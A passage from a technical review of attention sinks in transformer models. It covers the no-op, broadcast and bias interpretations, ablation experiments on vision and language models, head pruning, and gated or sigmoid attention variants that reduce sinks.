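If a is 0.9, and f(x_s) and r both have length 0.1, zeroing the value removes a vector of length 0.09. Blocking the attention instead multiplies r by ten, so a head that added almost nothing now adds a vector of length 1.

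### Two kinds of sink in vision models

Fesser and colleagues made these changes in pretrained vision transformers. They first looked for the sinks in three models that turn images into general-purpose vectors: DINOv2-L, the larger DINOv2-G, and a version of OpenCLIP. In all three, the main sink was the [CLS] token in the early layers and image patches in the deeper ones. In DINOv2-L, some heads had a sink for nearly 80 percent of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

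The sinks in DINOv2-G formed two groups when compared by the norm of their value vectors, relative to those of other tokens, and by the stable rank of the head's update. The stable rank is close to 1 when all positions receive multiples of the same vector. In the early and middle layers, most sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, as the no-op interpretation predicts. In the deeper layers, most had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank near 1, which makes them broadcast sinks. OpenAI's CLIP model also had both kinds.

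The boundary between the two groups is partly a matter of choice. When Fesser and colleagues counted sinks in a vision transformer they had trained, they classed a sink as no-op-like if its value norm was at most 0.2 times the average of the other tokens, and as broadcast-like if it was at least 0.5 times that average. The model had 0.45 sinks per image, about a quarter of which fell between the two cutoffs. The count also depends on how a sink is defined. They found 0.25 no-op-like sinks per image when 90 percent of positions had to give the same token at least half their attention, but 0.02 when every position had to.

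In the pretrained models, they then altered the sinks and measured how much the patches' final vectors changed:

| Change | No-op-like sinks | Broadcast-like sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little effect | Fairly small effect |
| Use the sink value from another image | Little effect | Fairly small effect |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large effect | Large effect |
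| Block attention to the sink | Large effect | Large effect |

The no-op-like sinks behaved like the sink in the small head that Fesser and colleagues had trained to do nothing on some tokens. The model can do without the sink's value vector, but it still needs the sink as a place to put attention. This is the best evidence so far that some heads in a large pretrained model use a sink as a no-op, because the test changes the value and the attention separately.

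For the broadcast-like sinks, zeroing shows that the model uses the vector, and the swaps test whether that vector describes the image. A vector from another image was much less disruptive than an ordinary token's, though the two should have been about equally disruptive if the sink's vector described the image. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the shared vector is largely the same for every image in the heads they tested. These sinks therefore fit the shared-vector reading better than the informative-token reading. The sink in the toy broadcast task is different, because swapping its value in the second layer changed the content that the model passed on.

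All these effects are changes in the model's internal vectors. A large change doesn't necessarily make the model worse at recognizing images, and a small one could still matter for a task that depends on fine distinctions.

### Shrinking the first token's vector in a language model

An experiment on a language model gave a different result. Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiplied the first token's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, where that token is a sink, without blocking any attention. On 128 educational web texts of 1,024 tokens each, perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell. They argue that shrinking the already short vector should have made little difference if the first token were only a place to put unneeded attention.

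Their deletion experiments support the same conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, they ranked the tokens by several measures of importance and set the value vectors of the highest or lowest ranked to zero at every layer. They excluded sinks from deletion in the main experiments. When they included them, zeroing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately.

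Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures ranked some of them among the least important tokens. Zeroing the lowest-ranked tokens damaged this model early on, which did not happen in the models with a single sink. Removing a token can therefore damage a model even when the token's measured contribution is among the lowest.

For these language models, the results count against the simplest version of the no-op interpretation, in which setting the sink's vector to zero would make no difference. They don't show what the vector is for, but in Llama-3.1-8B it cannot carry information about the text, because each head's value vector for BOS is the same for every text. Only the amount of this vector that each position receives varies.

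### Does the sink suppress other tokens?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that the first token, the attention sink, actively suppresses information from the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a cosine of about −0.2 between its value vector and those of later tokens, and about 0.2 among the later tokens. The later tokens' vectors tend towards a common direction, and the sink's vector points slightly away from it. When a head gives small weights to many tokens that are irrelevant to its function, their contributions add up to a drift in that common direction, and the sink's vector cancels some of it.

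To illustrate this, they plotted one head's outputs against a cone that contains 90 percent of the ordinary value vectors and is centered on their common direction. The shortest outputs lay outside the cone with the sink in place and inside it when the sink's value was set to zero. This shift is almost bound to happen, because without the sink's vector the output is a positively weighted average of the ordinary vectors and so tends to point in their common direction. The plot shows that the sink changes the direction of the shortest outputs, but not that their direction without it would harm the model.

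Their other argument concerns the length of the output. If the sink were only a null destination, they reason, the output should be shortest when the sink has all the attention. In the head they plotted, the shortest outputs occurred at a sink weight well below 1. They explain this with a formula. Let s be the sink's transformed value vector, and let w be the average of the other tokens' vectors, weighted by the attention each would have if the sink were absent. The output is a s + (1 − a) w, so

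‖o‖² = a² ‖s‖² + 2a(1 − a) s · w + (1 − a)² ‖w‖²

This is exact at each position, and it models the whole head if ‖w‖ and s · w stay roughly constant across positions. To check this, Cunningham and Muça Cirone plotted the length of the other tokens' combined term, and its dot product with s, against the sink's weight. In most layers, straight lines accounted for more than 70 or 80 percent of the variance in the median head. Part of that fit is automatic, because both quantities contain the factor 1 − a.

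The output is shortest at the weight

a = (‖w‖² − s · w) / ‖w − s‖²

The formula gives a weight of 1 or more, so that full attention to the sink is best, only if the cosine between s and w is at least ‖s‖ / ‖w‖. Suppose the sink's vector has length 0.2 and w has length 1. The table compares a sink whose vector has a cosine of −0.2 with w, one whose vector is perpendicular to w, and one whose vector is zero:

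| Sink's attention weight | Output length, cosine −0.2 | Output length, cosine 0 | Output length, zero vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 0.93 | 0.185 | 0.199 | 0.07 |
| 0.96 | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

With the opposing vector, the output is shortest at a weight of 0.93, where its length is about 0.185. With the perpendicular vector, it is shortest at a weight of 0.96, where its length is about 0.196, so opposition makes the minimum length only slightly smaller in this example. Any nonzero sink vector makes the output shortest below full weight, even if it doesn't oppose the others, unless it points far enough in the same direction as they do.

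The dip can be deeper if attention is spread over many tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's main text gives w the typical length of an ordinary value vector, but in their derivation w is an average of such vectors, which is usually shorter. For example, the average of twenty vectors of length 1, with equal weights and cosines of 0.2 among them, has length 0.49. With the opposing sink, the minimum then moves to a sink weight of 0.78, where the output has a length of about 0.15. The minimum length with the perpendicular sink is 0.19.

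The last column of the table shows a harder problem for the suppression account. Compared with a zero vector, the opposing vector makes the output slightly shorter at a weight of 0.5 but longer at 0.8 and above. The two output lengths are equal at a weight of two thirds, or at 0.8 if the sink's vector has length 0.1 instead of 0.2. An opposing sink can therefore shorten the output of a head that divides its attention, but once the sink has most of the attention, the output consists largely of the sink's own vector. Suppression can't be the reason a model needs that vector in its most sink-dominated heads, because a zero vector would make their outputs shorter.

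Cunningham and Muça Cirone's averages also fit poorly with suppression as the main effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 70.8 percent of the attention and has an average contribution weight of 14.2 percent, measured against the combined output of all the heads in a layer. This weight is far below the token's share of attention, but it is positive, so on average the token contributes in the direction of the layer's output. (The paper lists identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The figures for the 1-billion-parameter model are 63.2 and 24.3 percent.) The average could still hide many heads with negative contributions, and the measured cosines suggest that such heads exist.

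### A bias stored at the sink

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, propose instead that the extreme entries in a sink's residual vector act as a bias, a constant the model adds whatever the input. These entries occur at the first token in both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and also at the first full stop or line break in the 7B model. Across 100 texts, the two largest entries varied by about 5 percent of their size in the smaller model and about 1 percent in the larger one.

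The researchers changed these entries once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. They either set them to zero or replaced them with their averages over the 100 texts. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five sets of questions:

| Extreme entries | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
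|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of typical-sized entries did no harm. Llama-2-7B therefore depends on at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in that layer's vectors for a short sentence, but not on how their values vary from text to text.

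The collapse in the second row does not show that the sink's value vectors matter, because zeroing the extreme entries in the residual vector changes both the keys and the values that later layers compute from it. Sun, Chen and colleagues show that these entries attract the attention, so zeroing them also redirects attention to ordinary tokens. That redirection could break the model even if every sink value were zero.

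The third row suggests that sinks carry little information about the text. Replacing their extreme entries with an average should have destroyed any such information in those entries. The other entries have little room for it, because normalization shrinks them almost to nothing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore describe the resulting vectors as implicit parameters of the model.

According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* also found that the sinks' contribution to the attention output was nearly identical at every position, as if the layer had an additive bias.

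A fixed bias would explain why shrinking the first token's vector raises perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B, without assuming suppression. Llama's attention layers have no bias terms, so if the trained network relies on a constant, some token has to supply it. Setting the first token's value to zero then shifts the input of every later component away from the range it was trained on. The network may have adjusted to the constant even if it isn't useful. Similarly, removing a harmless value bias from BERT would do damage unless someone corrected the output bias to match.

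The comparison with a bias isn't exact, though, because each position receives the sink's vector multiplied by its own attention weight. A position that attends more to other tokens gets less of it, and later layers could in principle use that difference. One could test this by replacing the sink's term in each head with its average over positions. If perplexity stayed normal, the term would be working as a plain bias, whereas a rise would mean the model was also using the variation.

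### Sinks that label other tokens

The evidence that sinks carry usable information is stronger for those that appear later in a text. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks*, describe a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of the tokens that follow it, and each of them receives the sink's value vector, which acts as a tag. The residual stream carries the tag to deeper layers, which can use it to group related tokens.

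One head in layer 3 had two sinks. When its outputs were projected onto the two or three directions in which they varied most, they formed clear groups according to the sink each token had attended to. The tokens' residual vectors in deeper layers fell into the same groups. If the second sink stood at the start of a new sentence, for example, the groups could mark which sentence each token came from.

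Any head with two sinks whose value vectors differ should produce such groups in its output. Their persistence in deeper layers is more informative because it shows that the tag remains available to later heads, though not that those heads use it. An intervention could test whether they do by swapping the values of the two sinks and checking whether the model treats the tokens as if they had changed groups.

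The account also requires the sinks' value vectors to differ, because otherwise their tags would be indistinguishable. Many sinks may not meet this condition. In Llama-2-7B, tokens with massive activations have nearly identical vectors after normalization, so they would leave nearly identical tags. The mechanism therefore applies most naturally to sinks without massive activations, or to layers before those activations develop. Zhang, Khan and Papyan present it as an extension of the fixed-bias account to later sinks whose position depends on the text.

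### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how much each experiment changed. Fesser and colleagues sorted the sinks by value norm before altering them, so their no-op result concerns only heads where the sink's vector is short. Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled the first token's vector in every head of 29 layers, or 928 heads, whatever its length. They measured that the first token supplies about a seventh of a layer's output along that output's direction, so the model may need the heads' combined contribution even if a single head can do without its own. Zeroing the vector everywhere removes that contribution from every altered layer, and each layer after the first also receives an input distorted by the earlier changes.

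Shrinking the first token's vector only in the Llama heads where it is unusually short would make the two experiments more comparable. If perplexity stayed flat, the harm must come from the heads with longer sink vectors. If perplexity rose, the accumulation of many small terms would be the better explanation.

The effect also depends on what replaces the original value. Zeroing removes a constant along with any information, whereas substituting an average removes only the information. For both Fesser and colleagues' broadcast sinks and Sun, Chen and colleagues' massive activations, zeroing had a large effect and averaging had a much smaller one. In both cases, zeroing alone would have shown that the sink matters, but not that its contribution is mostly fixed.

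Blocking attention to sinks in an image generator can change the image with little effect on how well it matches the prompt, so the measured effect also depends on the metric. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3, which starts from noise and refines a whole image over many steps. At each step, they found the token with the most incoming attention in each head and blocked attention to it. Over 553 prompts, doing this in either one layer or three left a standard score for how well the image matches the prompt practically unchanged. Blocking the top five tokens slightly lowered a score trained on human preferences, by 0.002. But the images changed about six times as much as when they blocked the same number of random tokens.

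Wu and Summa contrast this with language models, where removing sinks can ruin the output. But the sinks in their study are much weaker. Even in the layer with the strongest concentration, a head's top token received only 9.5 percent of the attention on average. That is a large share for one token among more than 4,000, but blocking it raises the other weights by only about a tenth, whereas blocking a sink with 90 percent of the attention makes them ten times as large. The difference between the two kinds of model may therefore be due as much to how far blocking changes the other weights as to what the sinks do.

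### Switching off whole heads

If attending to a sink is a way to do nothing, it should be possible to switch off a head that attends mostly to a sink without harm. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They compared six ways to identify an inactive head:

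- a high average attention weight on the first token
- low entropy, meaning that attention concentrates on a few tokens
- a short value vector at the first token
- short value vectors on average
- a short head output at the last token
- a short head output on average

The researchers used six scores, each both as it stands and relative to the average of the other heads in the layer, for 12 in all. They recalculated the scores for each input and zeroed the heads that passed a threshold, so a head could be off for one question and on for the next. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and found the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original model's.

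| Model | Heads zeroed, chosen by first-token attention | Heads zeroed, chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34% | 8.05% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.55% | 7.49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

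First-token attention did better in only three models, by about one percentage point at most. The average length of a head's output, relative to other heads in its layer, was the best score in eight models and among the top three in 13. The comparison somewhat favours the alternatives, because the last column uses whichever of 11 scores did best for each model. But the gap is wide, and it also appears on two other tests. The averages were 10.0 and 21.4 percent on questions about everyday physics (PIQA), and 6.9 and 14.5 percent on sentences with ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande).

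Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the output lengths in this study before the output projection. When they measured them after the projection in three of the models, they could zero 8.3 percent of heads on average, compared with 8.6 percent when measuring before it, so the choice made little difference overall.

The OLMo-2 results look like the clearest evidence against using attention maps to identify inactive heads, but part of the failure comes from measuring attention to the wrong token. OLMo-2 has a second sink later in the text, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use its second token as a sink. The MMLU prompts are also around 3,000 tokens long, which leaves less attention for the first token. Selecting 15 percent of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU required lowering the threshold for first-token attention to 0.077. Many of the selected heads give more than 90 percent of their attention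 to other tokens, so they are hardly sink heads. On PIQA, the same share of heads corresponded to a threshold of 0.265. The threshold for relative output length barely changed, from 0.457 to 0.435.

Entropy doesn't depend on where the sink is, but it wasn't the best score for any of the models, plausibly because it treats all concentrated attention alike. A head that always attends to the previous token also has low entropy, and it may be doing something essential. The length of the output avoids both problems because it measures the result of the attention, whichever token receives it.

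More than 12 percent of heads may perform a no-op at some positions. Gu and colleagues found a first-token sink in almost every head of Llama-3-8B, and few of those heads are likely to perform no-ops throughout a text. The output score averages over all positions, so a head that contributes nothing at nine positions out of ten can still count as active if it contributes a lot at the tenth. Zeroing that head would remove its useful update.

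Whether a head is idle also depends on the kind of text, so a fixed list of useless heads would be misleading. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recount that Guo and colleagues had earlier zeroed three heads of Llama-2-7B one at a time and found that the effect could depend on whether the input was Wikipedia text or computer code. Heads that were dormant on Wikipedia text could be switched off there without raising the error.

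Zeroing heads has the same drawback as zeroing sink values. A head that adds the same long vector at every position passes on no information, but it counts as active because its output is long, and removing it could do harm. The share of heads that contribute nothing specific to the text could be higher than 12 percent. Replacing each head's output with its average would reveal such heads.

However, accuracy within 1 percent is a lenient standard. Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right option first, so the model's probabilities can shift a good deal without affecting the score. The score can also stay about the same if some answers become wrong while others become right. Another limitation is that the tests use a single pass through the model per question. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that when a model writes a long answer, one wrongly zeroed head can corrupt a token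 and everything that follows.

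## What happens to sinks when a model has another way to do nothing

A trained model may depend on its sinks only because its later layers adjusted to them during training. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the attention equation and training a model from scratch. If sinks form because softmax forces each head to attend to something, a model with another way to output nothing should not form them.

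If the sink vanished, that would show that the new model doesn't need one and that the old equation helped to produce it. What the sink's vector did in the original model would still be unclear, because the new network may perform the same function elsewhere. For example, an MLP could supply a constant that the sink used to supply. Most of these changes also let a head limit how much tokens mix, so a vanished sink is consistent with both Barbero and colleagues' over-mixing account and the no-op interpretation. A surviving sink would not refute either account, since a model doesn't always learn to use a new option. The most informative experiments change one property at a time, such as the normalization of the weights or the length of the sink's value vector.

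### Clipping and gating in small models

Bondarenko and colleagues designed two such changes in 2023 to remove extreme activations. They reasoned that a head can give ordinary tokens almost no attention only by widening the gap between their scores and the sink's. Softmax outputs never reach zero, so training keeps widening the gap, which requires ever larger activations.

Their clipped softmax stretches the attention weights a and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

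a′ = clip((ζ − γ) a + γ, 0, 1), with γ ≤ 0 and ζ ≥ 1

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. The texts in the BERT experiments had up to 128 tokens, and at that length evenly spread attention gives each token a weight below 0.008. A head can therefore output exactly zero by spreading its attention thinly. It can also keep using a sink and give every other token a weight of exactly zero.

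Their other change leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a gate:

output(i) = σ(G(xᵢ)) Σⱼ a(i, j) f(xⱼ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. G is a small learned network that takes the token being updated as input. A head can close its gate at one position and open it at another, regardless of where it attends.

The table compares both changes in BERT-base, a small generative model called OPT, and a vision transformer. "Peak" is the largest entry in the attention layers' output, averaged over test inputs.

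| Model | Result | Ordinary softmax | Clipped softmax | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 109 million parameters | Perplexity | 4.49 | 4.39 | 4.45 |
| | Peak | 735 | 21.5 | 39.2 |
| OPT, 125 million | Perplexity | 15.84 | 16.29 | 15.55 |
| | Peak | 340 | 63.2 | 8.7 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million | Accuracy | 80.75% | 80.89% | 81.01% |
| | Peak | 359 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Clipping only at the top of the range (ζ = 1.03, γ = 0) made no difference to BERT's peak, which stayed at 741. The exact zeros matter, as the argument predicts. Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why clipping made OPT worse. They also found that gates that start almost fully open leave the extreme activations in place, probably because they take too long to learn to close.

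These results support the idea that attention heads were pushing their outputs towards zero. They are weaker evidence about sinks, because Bondarenko and colleagues did not count sinks or compare value norms across the models, and a model can lose its extreme activations but keep its sinks.

### Weights that need not sum to 1

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* describes a simple experiment in which a head must output zero everywhere except at a trigger token. The softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first position at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation across 1,000 test sequences. ReLU attention, which gives negative scores zero weight and doesn't make the weights sum to 1, solved the task about as well with almost no weight on the first position.

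Gu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real text. They trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. Some models computed each weight as the sigmoid of its score, with or without dividing by the sum of the weights:

| Attention weights | Heads with a sink at the first token | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
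| Sigmoid, divided by their sum | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.44% | 3.70 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in normalization, which is good evidence that the fixed total of the attention weights produces the sinks. The result held in models with a billion parameters, where the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.11 percent with softmax to 2.46 percent with unnormalized sigmoid, although the prediction error rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. To count sinks in the unnormalized models, Gu and colleagues rescaled each head's weights to sum to 1, so the count reflects how a head's attention is divided, not the total amount.

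### A key with a value of zero

Gu and colleagues test the low-norm account most directly by keeping softmax and giving each head an extra key k\* that belongs to no token and has its own value vector v\*. Softmax assigns weight to k\* as it does to any other key, and the head adds v\* to its output in proportion to that weight. In one version, they fix v\* at zero, so k\* can absorb attention without adding anything to the output.

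| Addition to the model | Heads with a sink at the addition | Heads with a sink at the first token | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| A learned token before the text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| A learned key and value in each head | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| A learned key with a value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| A learned value without a key | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

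The zero-valued key replaced the first token as the sink without increasing prediction error. The value without a key, which adds the same constant at every position, hardly changed the number of sinks. In these small models, then, sinks served more to absorb attention than to supply a constant. Far more heads used the extra key as a sink than had used the first token, perhaps because the key is the same in every text while the first token varies.

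Gu and colleagues then gave the extra key a fixed value vector of increasing length, with only its first entry nonzero:

| Length of the fixed value vector | Heads with a sink at the extra key | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

As the vector got longer, fewer heads used the key, and at length 20 the sinks returned to the first token. A vector with equal entries gave a similar pattern, and the prediction error stayed between 3.71 and 3.73 throughout. The researchers set the length themselves and the attention changed in response, whereas most evidence on value norms is a correlation between short vectors and high attention.

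However, the vector's direction was arbitrary, and training could not change it. The experiment shows that heads avoid a sink that adds a long, useless vector. They can still form a sink that adds a long vector if that vector helps the model, as in Fesser and colleagues' toy broadcast task.

### A learned term in the softmax

GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight language models from OpenAI, has a simpler version of the zero-valued key. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, each head has a learned number b that enters the softmax alongside the token scores. The head then discards the share that b receives:

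a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (e^b + Σₖ exp(s(i, k)))

The weights on actual tokens can therefore sum to less than 1. According to Su and colleagues, MiMo-V2-Flash, another released language model, also has a learned number in each head's softmax denominator.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding e^b to the softmax denominator is equivalent to applying a gate. If Z is the sum of the exponentials of the token scores, each new weight is the ordinary softmax weight times Z / (Z + e^b) = σ(log Z − b). With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and b = 5, this factor is about 0.07, so the weights fall from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006. Subtracting 100 from all three scores now brings every weight close to zero, so uniformly low scores can indicate that nothing in the text is relevant.

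*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-20B still has sinks at the BOS token, particularly in the middle layers. The proposed explanation is that the learned term has no value vector, so the model cannot store a constant there and keeps using BOS for that purpose. This explanation would fit the shared-vector reading, but it remains a hypothesis.

The design of the term could also be responsible. In Gu and colleagues' models, the extra key's score depends on the token being updated. In GPT-OSS, b is the same for every token, so a head has less control over when it switches off. Measuring the length of the BOS value vectors would help separate these explanations. Ordinary lengths would make the stored constant more plausible, while near-zero lengths would suggest that the heads still need a null token.

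### Gates in larger language models

The largest controlled comparison comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They tested gates in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (2.54 billion of 15 billion in this case), and in dense models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their most effective design multiplies each entry of a head's output by its own gate, before the output projection:

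output(i) = (σ(xᵢ W_g) ⊙ Σⱼ a(i, j) vⱼ) W_O

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and W_g is a learned matrix. The table shows the mixture-of-experts models after 400 billion tokens of training:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, one per entry | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the output, one per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
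| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that can close at some positions and open at others. This is what the no-op interpretation predicts, since a head needs to switch off only where its function doesn't apply. A gate on the value vectors can't do this, because it scales an attended token by the same amount for every position that reads it. (Qiu and colleagues write that this gate does not reduce attention to the first token, but their own figures show a drop from 46.7 to 29.7 percent.)

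The improvement in perplexity doesn't show that the sinks were harmful, because the gate that cannot fall below 0.5 achieved nearly half of it while leaving the sink almost intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to nonlinearity, because without a gate the value matrix and output projection act as a single linear map. Extra parameters are an unlikely cause, since one gate per head adds only 1.6 million, and adding 400 million as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.964.

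In dense models trained for longer, on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate again removed the sink, and it lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130. After further training on longer texts, the gated and ungated models scored about the same on a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5). When Qiu and colleagues extended the context to 128,000 tokens without retraining, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly when the context is extended this way. They have released their gated models, but their main results cover attention and activation sizes, not value norms.

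*Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* does measure value norms, though only on Guo and colleagues' Bigram-Backcopy task. Its design computes a gate from each token's own value vector and applies it to that vector:

output(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) g(j) f(xⱼ), where g(j) = σ(vⱼ w) and w is a learned vector

The gated model learned the task as well as an ordinary transformer but did not develop the usual sink. It spread its attention more evenly, and the start token's value vector stayed about as long as the others. The proposed explanation is that a closed gate blocks most of the gradient that would otherwise shorten this vector, so high attention and small values no longer reinforce each other.

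In such a model, however, a normal value norm is weaker evidence that a token contributes much. Each token adds a(i, j) g(j) f(xⱼ), so a long vector with a nearly closed gate can contribute as little as a short vector without a gate. Norm-weighted attention therefore has to include the gate. The tests on real text measured only perplexity and extreme activations, so they don't settle whether the sinks disappear there too. Perplexity stayed at 4.52 in BERT and fell from 15.95 to 15.49 in OPT.

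### A vision model in which gating added sinks

Fesser and colleagues added Qiu and colleagues' output gate to a large vision transformer and trained it on ImageNet for 50 epochs. No-op-like sinks, which have short value vectors, disappeared, but broadcast-like sinks, which have longer ones, became about 40 times as common.

They also built a global pathway for shared information. In each layer, it forms one weighted average of all the tokens, transforms it and adds it to every token through a gate. The average has no position in the sequence, so it cannot become a sink. In the toy broadcast task, the pathway alone made no difference, and one token still received 91 percent of the attention in the second layer. Attention stopped carrying the message only after the researchers also penalized the part of the attention output that all tokens share. The largest share of attention on any one token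 then fell to 6 percent, with almost no change in error.

The table shows the vision models, with ImageNet accuracy and a score for labelling the regions of an image (on the Pascal VOC 2012 dataset, where 1 is perfect):

| Model | No-op-like sinks per image | Broadcast-like sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | Region labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.595 |
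| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.527 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.610 |

Fesser and colleagues conclude that giving a model an explicit way to do nothing pushes shared computation towards broadcast sinks, and that this pathway takes over much of that computation. The model with the fewest sinks also performed worst, so removing sinks is a poor goal in itself.

The sinks in this comparison are classified by value norms that leave out the output gate. When a gate is closed, the attention weights and value vectors behind it have no effect, so training puts no pressure on the head to shorten the sink's value vector or spread its attention. Some of the 3.80 broadcast-like sinks may therefore belong to idle heads that no longer need a short value vector. Measuring each head's output after multiplying it by its gate would show how many of these sinks actually broadcast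 anything.

The numbers are also small, since 3.80 sinks per image across 368 heads means that about 1 percent of heads have one. Under the stricter rule that every position must give the sink at least half its attention, the gated model still has more broadcast-like sinks than the ordinary one (1.56 against 0.02). The fall in no-op-like sinks disappears under that rule, because the ordinary model then has almost none. Fesser and colleagues trained each version once, and the two models with the pathway also started from a different scaling of their attention and MLP outputs, so the drop from 3.80 to 0.53 may not be due to the pathway and penalty alone.

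Registers, a milder change, are extra learned tokens that the model processes along with the image patches and discards at the end. In a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, these tokens received nearly all the attention that had gone to [CLS] and patch sinks. Most register sinks had short value vectors, while a smaller group had vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector everywhere. Registers thus moved both kinds of sink without eliminating either, as one would expect, since they leave softmax unchanged. In the study of value-state gating, adding registers to BERT even raised the peak activation from 812 to 1,206.

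Moving a sink can still be useful. In a separate set of vision transformers, each trained three times for 100 epochs, registers left ImageNet accuracy at about 69 percent but raised the region-labelling score from 0.438 to 0.499, probably because labelling regions depends on the vectors of individual patches, which no longer have to serve as sinks.

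## Does norm weighting identify the tokens that matter?

Norm-weighted attention measures how much a token adds to a head's output. The model may not need a large addition, and it may need a small one, because later layers can make little use of a long vector or depend on a short one. In a deletion test, researchers rank the tokens by some measure and see how much worse the model's predictions become when they remove the tokens at the top, and then when they remove those at the bottom instead. If the measure is good, removing the top tokens should do much more damage than removing the bottom ones, which should do little.

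### Deletion tests in four language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran both tests on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using school maths problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens. They compared four measures:

- the attention weight
- norm-weighted attention
- norm-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output
- the size of the contribution weight, which also reflects direction

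The last measure ignores the sign, so a token that opposes the output can rank as high as one that supports it. A token's score in a head is its average over all later positions. To remove a token from a head, the researchers set the token's value vector to zero but kept its key, so the other tokens' attention weights in that layer stayed the same.

On the maths problems, contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate, and raw attention did worst. Multiplying by the value norm helped, dividing by the output's length helped slightly more, and adding direction helped most. Cunningham and Muça Cirone plot the changes in perplexity without stating the values, so the order of the measures is clearer than the size of the gaps. Web text gave the same order, apart from a deviation for raw attention in DeepSeek-7B. With contribution weights, they could also remove more of the lowest-ranked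 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B before accuracy fell on MMLU, WinoGrande and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When they ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of within each layer, results were more erratic, but contribution weights still did better in most cases.

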